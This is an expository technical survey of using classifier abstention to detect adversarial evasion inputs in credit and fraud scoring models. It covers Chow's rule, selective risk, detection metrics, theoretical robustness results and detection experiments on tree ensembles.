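# Using classifier abstention to detect adversarial inputs in scoring models

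## How a scoring model abstains and how its inputs are attacked

A scoring model is a classifier that turns the details of an application or a transaction into a number, usually an estimated probability of default or fraud. Lenders and payment companies use that number to approve a case, decline it or refer it to a person. Some systems add a rejection rule, which computes a second number for each input, the abstention score, and withholds a decision when that score passes a threshold. The rule is usually meant to prevent mistakes on difficult cases. But fraudsters alter what they submit to fool the model, and if the alterations also raise the abstention score, the same rule could help detect them.

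Most direct tests of whether abstention can detect adversarial inputs use images, while most attack tests on credit and fraud data do not include abstention.

### Abstaining and declining

With a few exceptions, lenders must run every mortgage that the US Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures through TOTAL, a scoring model developed by the federal housing department, HUD. HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard* page lists two possible results. "Accept" means that the FHA will insure the loan without a manual underwriting review, except in some special cases. "Refer" means that a human underwriter must assess it. TOTAL has no result for refusing a loan, and HUD forbids lenders to approve or deny one on the model's assessment alone.

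Radar, the fraud screening system of the payment company Stripe, gives each card payment a risk score from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a guide for merchants, Radar by default blocks payments that score 75 or more. It allows payments that score from 65 to 74, which count as elevated risk, but merchants on some plans can send them to a manual review queue. The risk score here is also the abstention score, and the rejection rule is to abstain when the score falls in the band just below the blocking threshold.

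When a model abstains, the case stays open for someone else to decide, whereas an applicant declined by a lender does not get the loan. *FiFAR* (2023), a data set of bank account applications for research on how models and human reviewers share work, treats a fraud prediction as a declined application. An honest applicant wrongly predicted to be committing fraud may be left without an account or access to credit.

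*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a study of AI and discrimination law, argues that abstention splits loan applicants into two tracks, only one of which has the speed and consistency of a model. Two people of similar creditworthiness can end up on different tracks because the model had less training data on one person's group. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest lender could misuse abstention deliberately. The lender could train its model to report low confidence on people it wants to avoid, label them "uncertain", and let slow reviews and extra demands drive them away without formally denying them.

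### Chow's rule

Chow's rule, from 1970, is the standard account of when a model should abstain. It assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong decision, 0 to a right one and c to an abstention. A model that picks the most probable class has an expected loss of one minus that class's probability, and it should abstain when this exceeds c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) spells out the two-class form. With c = 0.2, the model predicts fraud when the probability of fraud is above 0.8, predicts a legitimate payment when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. The paper keeps c below 0.5 because the more probable of two classes always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the model would never abstain with c at 0.5 or above.

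Real fraud costs are more unequal than that. Suppose a missed fraud costs 500, a blocked good customer costs 20, a review costs 5, and the reviewer is always right. For a payment with fraud probability p, the expected costs of approving, blocking and reviewing are as follows.

| Decision | Expected cost | Cheapest when |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 500p | p is below 0.01 |
| Refer to a reviewer | 5 | p is between 0.01 and 0.75 |
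| Decline | 20(1 − p) | p is above 0.75 |

Approving costs less than review when 500p is less than 5, and declining costs less than review when 20(1 − p) is less than 5. Without reviewers, approving and declining would each cost about 19 at a fraud probability of 20/520, or about 0.038. Review is therefore worth having at any price below about 19.

The band is very lopsided. A payment with a 2% chance of fraud goes to a reviewer, although Chow's rule with c = 0.2 would approve it because the model gives a 98% probability that it is legitimate. Both rules follow the same logic. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that Chow's two-class rule is equivalent to running two classifiers with different cost thresholds and abstaining where they disagree. In the fraud example, those thresholds are 0.01 and 0.75.

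Whether to flag a transaction depends on the relative costs of false alarms and missed fraud, which are contestable. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (Bourla, 2026) counts a false alarm as 13 times as costly as a missed fraud, since a customer whom the bank wrongly turns away may take years of business elsewhere. Under that weighting, flagging a transaction lowers the expected cost only if the probability of fraud is above 13/14, or about 93%. On a test set of online purchases, Bourla's detector at its ordinary setting had a higher cost than flagging nothing (5,393 against 4,064).

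A more basic condition for Chow's rule to be optimal is that the probabilities are true, and a model has only estimates. Suppose a payment with a stolen card gets an estimate of 0.30, which would send it to review. The thief then changes the amount and a few other details, and the estimate drops to 0.004. The expected cost of approval, calculated from that estimate, is now 2, but the actual loss is 500.

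### Ambiguity and novelty

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. The first, ambiguity rejection, covers inputs near the model's decision boundary, where the model can err for two reasons that more training data of the same sort does not fix. Two applicants may have identical files, yet one repays while the other defaults. Or the model may be too simple to follow the real boundary, as when a straight line has to separate groups that a curve divides.

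Novelty rejection covers inputs that are unlike the training data, such as readings from a broken sensor, cases from a population that has drifted, or an applicant with a history that nobody in the data had. Hendrickx and colleagues also list adversarial inputs under this heading. This assumes that attackers' inputs will differ from the training data, which is doubtful for fraud, where the attacker's aim may be to look ordinary.

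The type of model limits the reasons for which it can abstain. Logistic regression, decision trees and standard neural networks learn how features relate to outcomes. Their outputs can show that a case is close to the decision boundary, but not how common similar cases are. Logistic regression, for example, gives more confident predictions the farther an input is from the boundary, even in regions with no training data. Methods that measure how densely the training data fill each region can identify unusual cases, but not whether they are close to the boundary. A model of the full joint distribution of features and outcomes can identify both kinds of case, but it is hard to estimate when there are many features.

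*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on financial models, describes gradient-boosted trees (large sums of small decision trees) as a common production choice. In credit and fraud scoring, such a model supports ambiguity rejection without modification, but a bank that wants novelty rejection has to build a second model.

### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage and selective risk describe how a rejection rule performs on ordinary data. Coverage is the share of inputs the model decides, and selective risk is the error rate among those inputs. If a lender's model decides 9,000 of 10,000 applications and gets 180 of them wrong, coverage is 90% and selective risk is 2%. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) defines selective risk as the expected loss on accepted inputs divided by coverage. Neither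 number means much alone, because a model can usually lower its error rate by deciding fewer cases.

Chow's rule derives the threshold from costs. The other common method derives it from a coverage target. For 90% coverage, the lender ranks a held-out set of cases by the model's confidence and has the model abstain on any case below the tenth percentile. The lender doesn't need to estimate the cost of a mistake, but the model will abstain on about a tenth of cases however many are hard.

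Selective risk can make a fraud model look better than it is. In the account-opening data of *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), about 1% of applications are fraudulent. A model that approves every application catches no fraud, yet it has full coverage and a selective risk of about 1%.

### Adversarial inputs and those who make them

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make the model get it wrong. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies these attacks as evasion in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, meaning that the attacker changes the input but not the trained model.

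Researchers usually give the attacker a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed under a stated measure of size. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lets every pixel value move by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255 in one of its image tests. Zeng and colleagues rescale the numerical columns of financial records to a standard deviation of 1, then by default let each column move by up to 0.1. If incomes have a standard deviation of 30,000, the attacker can add or remove up to 3,000.

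Budgets of this kind suit images better than loan applications. In an image, a small budget represents a change that a viewer would not notice. Nobody looks at a loan file that a model approves automatically, so an applicant who lies about income has no reason to stop at a tenth of a standard deviation. But the applicant cannot change the credit bureau's records at all, as Zeng and colleagues stress, and the altered application must also satisfy the data's validity rules.

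Attackers with white-box access have the model itself and can calculate how each feature moves the score. A typical attack takes a small step in the most damaging direction, pulls the result back inside the budget if it has strayed, and repeats. Attackers with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Score-based attacks use the model's confidence, while decision-based attacks use only the final label. Someone who tries stolen cards on a shop's website is limited to decision-based attacks, because they learn only whether each payment went through. NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also train a substitute model and attack it with full access, hoping that the result also fools the real target. Boosted trees have no gradients to follow, so Zeng and colleagues judge their robustness mainly by black-box attacks.

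A fixed attacker targets the scoring model without accounting for the rejection rule. An adaptive attacker knows the rule and searches, within the same budget, for inputs that are both misclassified and accepted. Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, observe that several prominent early attacks assumed complete knowledge of the classifier and none of any detector. A result labelled "white-box" may therefore come from a fixed attacker. NIST's definition of the term also includes attackers who know the defences, so the label alone does not show whether an attacker knew the rejection rule.

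The attacker's objective also determines where the altered input ends up. NIST describes two founding methods. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that flips the prediction. This search tends to stop just across the decision boundary, where ambiguity rejection is most likely to catch the input. Biggio and colleagues instead changed the input to maximize the model's confidence in the wrong class, so a rule that abstains on low confidence will let it through.

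### Measuring an alarm

To test how well an abstention score detects adversarial inputs, researchers compare its values on adversarial and clean inputs. They usually summarize the comparison with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no bank would use. For example, a score that ranks 95% of clean inputs below every adversarial input and the other 5% above every adversarial input has an AUROC of 0.95. But if a bank can flag only 1% of clean inputs, it has to set the threshold above every adversarial input, and it catches no attacks. A second score ranks half of the adversarial inputs above all clean ones and cannot tell the other half from clean inputs. Its AUROC is only 0.75, but it catches half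 of all attacks with no false alarms, so most fraud teams would prefer it.

Institutions tolerate only low false alarm rates. For account opening, *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* measures detection at a false positive rate of 5%, a limit that banks usually require for fear of losing customers, and *FiFAR* uses the same figure. For online purchases, Bourla sets a limit of 0.15%, and the resulting detector catches 28% of ordinary fraud (fraud without any deliberate attack on the model) at an actual false positive rate of 0.167%. On a million legitimate payments a day, a 5% rate would mean 50,000 false alarms and a 0.15% rate would mean 1,500. Where attacks are rare, even 1,500 false alarms can far outnumber real attacks.

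When abstentions are treated as attack warnings, the false alarm rate is one minus the rejection rule's coverage on clean inputs. If a lender refers 10% of ordinary applications to keep selective risk down and treats each referral as an attack warning, its false alarm rate is 10%. Many of these referrals may be worth making because the cases are hard, but they are still false alarms for attack detection.

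### Altered, misclassified or unusual

Researchers want rejection rules to catch inputs that somebody altered, inputs the model will misclassify, and unusual inputs. These three groups overlap less than one might expect.

| Case | Altered | Misclassified | Unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant inflates an income that was already high enough | Yes | No | No |
| A borrower with an ordinary file gets a loan and defaults | No | Yes | No |
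| The model rightly approves an applicant with a rare source of income | No | No | Yes |
| A fraudster copies a good customer's profile and gets through | Yes | Yes | No |

Pang and colleagues show how much the first two targets can differ. They attacked image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A classifier trained on attacked images still labelled 53.6% of the newly attacked test images correctly. A detector that caught every altered image would have rejected all of those correct answers, so Pang and colleagues argue for rejecting the inputs the model will get wrong. The distinction hardly mattered for a classifier with ordinary training, which got only 0.22% of attacked images right. Rejecting its low-confidence decisions did not help. With a confidence threshold that kept at least 95% of its correct decisions, its accuracy on the attacked images it accepted was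 0.18%.

Miller and colleagues argue instead that correctly classifying an input has no legitimate use if the attacker made it and is the only one who wants the answer. Detecting the attack is useful, because the operator can then block the attacker, call in a person or take a more cautious action. They give financial transactions as one example of where such caution applies. Lending falls somewhere between the two positions. The lender needs the right decision on the loan, but would probably also like to know about the inflated income in the first row of the table, even though it changed nothing.

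Detecting unusual inputs is a different task from predicting errors. Separate research communities studied the two for years, until *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) benchmarked their methods against one another for the first time, on images. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) show in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* that improving performance on one task can worsen it on the other. They trained one image classifier in the standard way and another with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training picture into another. The CutMix classifier was better at telling handwritten digits from the photographs it had trained on, but its confidence was a worse guide to its own mistakes on photographs, as measured by selective risk across all levels of coverage. Li and colleagues recommend using two scores, each with its own threshold, one for each task.

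Even then, they find that the score for unusual inputs helps mainly when inputs are very different from the training data, and adds little when they are close to it. A record that an attacker has altered within a small budget will usually be close, and so will the copied profile in the last row of the table. If the model is also confident about the copied profile, neither novelty rejection nor ambiguity rejection will stop it.

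## What theory says a classifier gains from abstaining

A model that abstains on more inputs stops more attacks, but it also leaves more honest customers without a decision. Theorists have analyzed this tradeoff and identified which assumptions about the attacker make abstaining worthwhile. Their theorems apply to any data that meets the assumptions, but the accompanying experiments use images.

### The price on clean inputs

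In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) study a two-class model with a fixed decision boundary. The nominal error is the share of clean inputs that the model misclassifies or abstains on. The adversarial error is the share of attacked inputs that the model misclassifies, so abstaining on an attacked input does not count as an error. They prove that enlarging the region where the model abstains raises the nominal error and lowers the adversarial error, wherever that region lies.

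To prove this, suppose the model starts to abstain on an extra strip of inputs. Clean inputs in the strip that it used to get right now count as errors, and those it used to get wrong still do. The nominal error therefore rises by the share of clean inputs that the model used to get right there, and the adversarial error falls by the share of attacked inputs that it used to get wrong there. So abstaining on more inputs can't lower the nominal error or raise the adversarial error.

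Much of this follows from the definitions, since the nominal error counts an abstention the same as a mistake. But in the previous section's fraud example, a review cost 5 and a missed fraud cost 500, so the bank would swap some mistakes for reviews. The theorem also compares a region only with one that contains it. Two different regions can withhold the same share of clean inputs and stop very different numbers of attacks.

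In a simple numerical example of this trade-off, two equally common classes share a single feature, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −1 in one class and +1 in the other. The model's boundary is at 0. An attacker can shift any input by 1 towards the other class, and shifting every input this way moves both means to 0.

| Model abstains between | Clean inputs withheld | Clean inputs decided wrongly | Attacked inputs withheld | Attacked inputs decided wrongly |
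|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstains | 0% | 15.9% | 0% | 50.0% |
| −0.1 and 0.1 | 4.8% | 13.6% | 8.0% | 46.0% |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 24.2% | 6.7% | 38.3% | 30.9% |
| −1 and 1 | 47.7% | 2.3% | 68.3% | 15.9% |

If the model abstains on scores between −1 and 1, accepted errors under attack fall from 50% to 15.9%, but the model also abstains on 47.7% of clean inputs. The nominal error, which counts both abstentions and wrong decisions, rises from 15.9% to 50%.

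The 15.9% also holds against an adaptive attacker. To get past the band, an input from the lower class has to end up above 1, so it must have started above 0, where the model would have misclassified it even without an attack.

This rule is weak at detecting attacks. An abstention score based on closeness to the boundary has an AUROC of about 0.64 here. At the 5% false alarm rate usual for account opening, the band can be only slightly wider than −0.1 to 0.1, and it catches about 8% of attacked inputs.

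Abstaining helps most right at the decision boundary, where giving up one percentage point of correct clean decisions removes about 1.65 points of accepted errors under attack. The gain falls to one point when the band reaches ±0.5 and to about 0.6 points at ±1. These percentages are of clean and attacked inputs respectively, so if one input in a thousand is an attack, a point of clean decisions is about a thousand times as many cases as a point of attacks. For a single feature, Al Makdah and colleagues show that the best region for a given nominal error must have the same trade-off rate at each of its edges.

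They also tested the trade-off on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using four classifiers that abstained when their highest class probability fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold increased the nominal error and reduced the adversarial error for all four. In the classifier with the loosest limit on how sharply its output could change, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 expanded the region of abstention to only about a tenth of the input space. Raising it from 0.95 to 1 expanded the region to the whole space. For such a model, a small change to a high threshold can greatly change the number of referrals.

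### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting an attack is as hard as classifying the attacked input correctly, apart from a factor of two in the size of the attack and a possibly enormous amount of computation. Detection sounds easier because the model only has to flag the input as suspicious.

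A detector here is a classifier that can abstain. It is robust on a clean input x at distance e if it labels x correctly without abstaining and, for every altered version of x within distance e, either gives the right label or abstains. If a detector is robust in this sense on 90% of clean inputs, Tramèr can use it to build a classifier that never abstains and that labels at least 90% of inputs correctly under every alteration of up to e/2.

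1. Run the detector on z. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If the detector abstains, search all the inputs within e/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and return the label it gives there.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose an attacker changes a clean input x, on which the detector is robust, into an input z at most e/2 away.

- If the detector gives z a label, the label is right, because z is within e of x.
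- If the detector abstains on z, the search must find something. The original x lies within e/2 of z, and the detector accepts x.
- The search may find some other accepted point w instead of x. But w is at most e/2 from z, and z is at most e/2 from x, so w is at most e from x. The detector is robust on x up to distance e and it accepts w, so its label for w is right.

The new classifier therefore classifies z correctly in every case. It is also at least as accurate as the detector on clean inputs, because it gives the same label as the detector whenever the detector doesn't abstain.

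The factor of two is exact for the two normal classes. With the band from −0.5 to 0.5, the detector fails on 30.9% of inputs against shifts of up to 1, counting withheld clean inputs as failures. Tramèr's construction gives each withheld input the label used at the nearer edge of the band, which produces the plain classifier with its boundary at 0. That classifier also fails on 30.9% of inputs, but against shifts of up to 0.5, half as large.

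Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at e/2 becomes a detector robust at e if it abstains whenever some input within e/2 would get a different label. This detector may be less accurate on clean inputs, since it abstains on every clean input within e/2 of a boundary.

The search in step 2 is the obstacle to using the first construction. For a neural network, finding an accepted input inside a high-dimensional region is a non-convex optimization problem, and no known method solves such problems reliably in reasonable time. However, the construction needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that data limit the robustness of today's classifiers more than computing power does, so a highly robust classifier would be surprising even if it ran very slowly.

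That makes the theorem a test of whether a detector's reported results are plausible. Tramèr compared the reported robustness of 14 published image detectors at distance e with that of the best known classifiers at e/2. For 12 of the 14, the reported results implied a classifier far better than any that existed. For instance, Miller and colleagues' 2019 results amounted to at least 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs at a distance of 2.9, while the best classifier at half that distance reached 30%. Tramèr thinks it more likely that the researchers overestimated their detectors than that they unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification. Most of them had tested only fixed attackers, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors.

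The factor of two holds almost exactly for defences whose robustness has been proved mathematically. One such classifier is provably right on 39% of CIFAR-10 images when every pixel can change by up to 4 steps out of 255, and the comparable detector is provably robust on 37% when the limit is 8 steps.

The theorem only partly applies to credit and fraud data. It requires a distance that is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, but the effort needed to change an application is often lopsided, since overstating an income is quick while lengthening a credit history takes years. And if distance means the number of fields changed, a detector that is robust to one change yields a classifier that is robust to half a change, which guarantees nothing because a field can't be half changed. Similarly, a parity bit can show that one bit in a message has flipped but not which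 one. So for an attacker who can change only one field, detection could be much easier than correct classification.

The theorem applies again when two fields are changed, and the search may even be practical. If an applicant can edit ten fields with five possible values each, only 40 other applications differ from the submitted one by a single change. If a supplier advertises a detector that withstands two edits, the lender could build the classifier that the theorem implies and test it against one edit.

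### Attacks in random directions

Tramèr's result concerns attackers who can change an input only by a limited amount. When an attacker can make changes of any size, abstaining may be the only defence. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a particular kind of attack. A neural network turns each input into a vector of n features, and the attacker can move that vector any distance along a random direction or, more generally, within a random k-dimensional subspace. The attacker knows the model, the input and the subspace.

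Any classifier that never abstains does badly here. In a very large ball around the data, at least one class occupies no more than half of the volume. For nearly every input from that class, an attacker who moves in a random direction therefore has almost an even chance of reaching a point with the wrong label.

Now let the model give an input the label of its nearest training example if that example is closer than a threshold τ, and abstain otherwise. Most of the space becomes a region of abstention, and the attacker succeeds only if the random line happens to pass within τ of a training example from another class. If that example is ten times τ away, the chance is about 6.4% in two dimensions, 0.5% in three and 0.04% in four. For m training examples, with the nearest one from another class at distance r, the chance of a successful attack is at most

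m(cτ / (r√(1 − k/n)))^(n−k) + m·c₀^(n−k),

where c and c₀ are constants and c₀ is below 1. This becomes tiny when n is large, τ is small compared with r, and the attacker controls few dimensions. A small τ also means more abstentions on clean inputs. Balcan and colleagues show that these stay rare if nearly all clean inputs fall in dense clusters no wider than τ.

A lender could not rely on either assumption. Borrowers who will default are not clustered far from those who will repay, and some defaulters have files identical to those of repayers. Fraudsters also don't move at random. An applicant who can edit five fields out of twenty moves within the same subspace every time, and will look for the point in it closest to a good customer. Balcan and colleagues extend the result to attackers whose subspaces are up to κ times as concentrated as random ones, and the bound grows in proportion to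 κ. If the attacker always uses the same subspace, κ has no limit and the guarantee disappears.

The rule is a form of novelty rejection that a bank could easily run. The bank could also measure how often changing only the editable fields would bring a known fraud within τ of a good customer. That would be a test on the bank's own data, and the theorem would not support it.

### Arbitrary inputs in a batch

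*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops the restriction on directions as well. The attacker knows everything about the method, has unlimited computing power and can submit any inputs. In return, the model receives the whole batch of unlabeled test inputs before it classifies or abstains on any of them.

Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee both a low error rate on the test batch and a low rate of abstention on inputs from the training distribution, provided that the set of rules from which the model chooses has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible the rules are. It is the size of the largest group of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Linear rules on 20 features have a VC dimension of 21.

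Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, describes the algorithm, Rejectron. It trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled data, then searches for another classifier that agrees with the first on nearly all the training data but disagrees on many inputs in the test batch. The model abstains wherever the two differ, because the training data give no reason to prefer either one. Rejectron then repeats the search to find more such classifiers. The inputs it abstains on include those far from all training data and any suspiciously dense cluster of test inputs that another classifier could plausibly label the other way.

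A lender that decides applications overnight has a batch of this kind, and a fraud ring that submits hundreds of similar applications would create such a cluster. A card payment needs an answer within moments, so a payment company could use only earlier payments as its batch, and an attacker can change tactics in the meantime.

The guarantee also applies to the batch as a whole, which makes it weak where fraud is rare. If the error and abstention rates are set equal, each is about √(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithms, where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of training examples. For linear rules on 20 features and a million labelled applications, that is 0.46%. If 1% of applications are fraudulent, errors on 0.46% of all applications could mean missing almost half of the fraud. Reducing the rate to 0.1% would take 21 million labelled applications. A single altered application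 barely affects the total, so the algorithm can meet the guarantee without abstaining on it.

Labels are a further difficulty, because the main guarantee assumes that one rule in the set labels every input correctly and that the labelled examples come from the clean distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues also give results for noisy labels. But lenders learn who repays only among the applicants they approved, and a bank's history will contain some undetected frauds.

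### Inputs that arrive one at a time

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) uses a model closer to how payments arrive. Inputs come one at a time. Before each one, the attacker chooses whether to let a clean input be drawn at random or to inject their own, and they can inject as many inputs as they like, with any content. The classifier decides or abstains, then learns the correct label, but never finds out which inputs the attacker injected. It is penalized for wrong decisions on any input, but for abstentions only on clean ones.

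The simplest case is a rule with a single cutoff. Suppose that every borrower with an income above some unknown figure repays and every borrower below it defaults. So far, the highest income among defaulters is 30,000 and the lowest among those who repaid is 34,000, which leaves a gap where the classifier can't tell who will repay. If it must always answer, an attacker can keep submitting incomes inside the gap and cause a mistake each time. A classifier that abstains inside the gap never makes a mistake, and it rarely abstains on clean inputs. After n clean inputs, the next one falls in the gap only if it is closer to the cutoff than all earlier ones on its side, and the probability of this is about 2/n. Over a million inputs, this adds up to about 28 abstentions.

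Abstaining whenever the answer is uncertain does not work for richer sets of rules, because almost every input can remain uncertain. Goel and colleagues therefore measure how much doubt each possible label would leave. Their measure is the probability that the rules that fit the data so far could label k fresh clean inputs in every possible way. They recompute this probability for the rules that would remain if the new input were labelled 0, and again for those that would remain if it were labelled 1. If both values stay above 60% of the current one, the classifier abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the higher value. Each mistake then lowers the measure by at least 40%, so the classifier cannot make many mistakes. On clean inputs, both values are rarely high at once, so it rarely abstains on them.

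For a sequence of T inputs, this gives at most d² log T expected mistakes and 6d expected abstentions on clean inputs, however many inputs the attacker injects. Heinzler's master's thesis, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), corrects some inaccuracies in the arguments. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reduces the bound on expected mistakes to the order of d log T by tracking all values of k together.

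Both results require the classifier to know the distribution of clean inputs. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, call this an important practical limitation and give the first guarantee that avoids it for every set of rules with a finite VC dimension. But Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that not knowing the distribution unavoidably worsens performance. Even for some sets of rules with a VC dimension of 1, the total number of mistakes and abstentions on clean inputs must be at least on the order of √T.

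In the proof, the attacker splits the sequence into about √T blocks and draws each from a different distribution. Only one block is clean, and the stream looks the same whichever one it is. On each input, the classifier has about a 1/√T chance of being wrong if it predicts, and about the same chance of rejecting a clean input if it abstains. Over T inputs, either choice leads to about √T errors, counting each abstention on a clean input as an error.

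For linear rules on 20 features and a million inputs, the guarantees come to roughly the following.

| Guarantee | Clean distribution | Mistakes | Abstentions on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Known | 6,100 | 126 |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Known | 1,000 | 2 |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Unknown | 4,600, before constants | 4,600, before constants |

The last row assumes that the attacker fixes all injections in advance, so the attacker may know the rejection rule but cannot react to the classifier's decisions. People who test stolen cards do react, by trying another card or another amount when a payment fails. For linear rules and some other structured sets, Blanchard and colleagues give weaker guarantees against attackers who react.

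No payment company could meet the conditions of the first two rows. A company may have hundreds of millions of past payments, but Edelman and Goel point out that the 2023 method needs exact answers to questions about the distribution. Getting those answers naively would take a number of samples that grows like T to a power proportional to d. The distribution would also have to stay fixed, but spending changes with every holiday season.

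The theorems also assume unrealistic feedback. Goel and colleagues show that their method still works if the label stays hidden after an abstention, and Blanchard and colleagues show the same for an unknown distribution. In lending, though, the label stays hidden after an applicant is declined, because nobody learns whether that person would have repaid. Even for approved loans, a default can take months to appear, while the theorems assume that the label arrives before the next input. Blanchard and colleagues take their motivating example from computer processors, which guess a program's next step to save time, and the right answer always emerges a moment later.

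Allowing a classifier to abstain on injected inputs without penalty also suits processors better than banks. A bank pays its reviewers for every referral, so an attacker who injects a million suspicious payments could overwhelm them without changing either number in the guarantee.

These theorems limit the classifier's mistakes and its abstentions on clean inputs, but they don't establish what share of attacks it flags. Goel and colleagues note that the classifier doesn't need to detect an injected input that it can label correctly.

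### Noisy labels

All the sequential results above assume that one rule labels every input correctly, including the injected ones. Fraud breaks this assumption when a thief copies a good customer's profile. The same record is then legitimate when it comes from the customer and fraudulent when it comes from the thief, so no rule can label both correctly.

Heinzler gives the first guarantee for noisy labels, where each label is wrong with a fixed probability η below one half. The guarantee covers rules with a single cutoff and a known distribution of clean inputs. Because any single label may be wrong, the classifier collects a group of labelled inputs from the middle of the uncertain region, then discards the cutoffs that fit the group much worse than the best one does. In expectation, it departs from the true cutoff at most once over T inputs, and its abstentions on clean inputs grow like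 the square of log T. The constants are large, so with 10% of labels wrong and a million inputs, the bound allows about 28,000 abstentions on clean inputs, compared with about 28 when no labels are wrong.

A lender might accept a referral rate of 2.8%, but not the other conditions. Credit models use many features, and their errors are not evenly spread. A label is much more likely to be misleading for a borderline applicant or a copied profile than for someone with a long record of repayment.

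Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, removes most of these restrictions. The labels can be arbitrary, the clean distribution can be unknown, and the attacker can react to every decision. The result covers linear rules and some neural networks, and a version works when labels stay hidden after abstentions. The method surrounds each candidate rule with a pair of rules. One predicts 1 only when the candidate does, and the other always predicts 1 when the candidate does. When the two rules agree, the pair gives the candidate's answer, and when they disagree, it abstains. A pair therefore never makes more mistakes than its candidate. The classifier picks a pair at random for each input and is more likely to pick pairs that have made fewer mistakes.

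When errors and abstentions are balanced, both grow like T^(2/3), apart from factors that depend on the set of rules. Those factors matter at the scale of a bank. For linear rules on 20 features and a million inputs, the formulas give about 187,000 extra mistakes and 239,000 abstentions on clean inputs, before constants. If 1% of a bank's payments were fraudulent, approving all million would produce only 10,000 mistakes. The guarantee becomes informative only for far longer sequences or far simpler rules.

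The mistakes are "extra" because Montasser compares the classifier with the best single rule in the set, judged after the fact. The guarantee requires no assumption about labels that a bank would have to meet. But if thieves copy good customers, the best rule also approves the copies, and the guarantee allows the classifier to make the same mistakes.

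## Detection experiments with attackers who ignore the rejection rule

The theorems don't determine what share of attacks a particular abstention score would flag, so researchers measure it by experiment. The experiments in this section use fixed attackers, who ignore the abstention score and so are the easiest case for a defender.

The experiments closest to credit and fraud scoring use tree ensembles. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2022) compares five abstention scores on boosted trees and random forests. In a boosted ensemble, each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. A random forest trains its trees separately on random samples of the data and averages their outputs. *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Perini and colleagues, 2023) extends the comparison to more kinds of attack.

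### Ambiguity and output configurations

The simplest of the five scores is ambiguity, defined as 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the model's probability for one of the two classes. This is twice the probability of the less likely class, so it equals 1 when p is 0.5, 0.2 when p is 0.9, and 0 when p is 0 or 1. Abstaining when the score is high is a form of ambiguity rejection, and it takes almost no extra computation because the scoring model already produces p.

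The formula treats 0.5 as the cutoff between the two decisions, but a fraud model's cutoff may be much lower. In the earlier payment example without reviewers, approving and declining cost the same at a fraud probability of about 0.038. If a thief stopped just below that point, the payment would have an ambiguity of about 0.08, while a payment with a fraud probability of 0.5, which the bank would decline, would have the maximum of 1. A bank would need to measure closeness to its own cutoff instead.

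Each tree in the model puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether income is below 40,000, until the input reaches a leaf, which holds that tree's contribution to the prediction. The list of leaves that an input reaches, one per tree, is its output configuration. Devos and colleagues' output-configuration score compares this list with the lists for correctly classified training cases that have the same predicted label. The score is the number of leaves that differ between the input's list and the most similar of these.

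Suppose a lender's model has five trees with four leaves each. The table gives the leaf that each case reaches.

| Case | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Tree 4 | Tree 5 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past borrower A | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Repays |
| Past borrower B | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Repays |
| Past borrower C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Defaults |
| Honest applicant | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | Repays |
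| Altered application | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Repays |

The altered application started out like borrower C's. The applicant then changed two fields, which moved the application to new leaves in trees 1 and 5. Those leaves predict repayment strongly enough to outweigh the other three trees.

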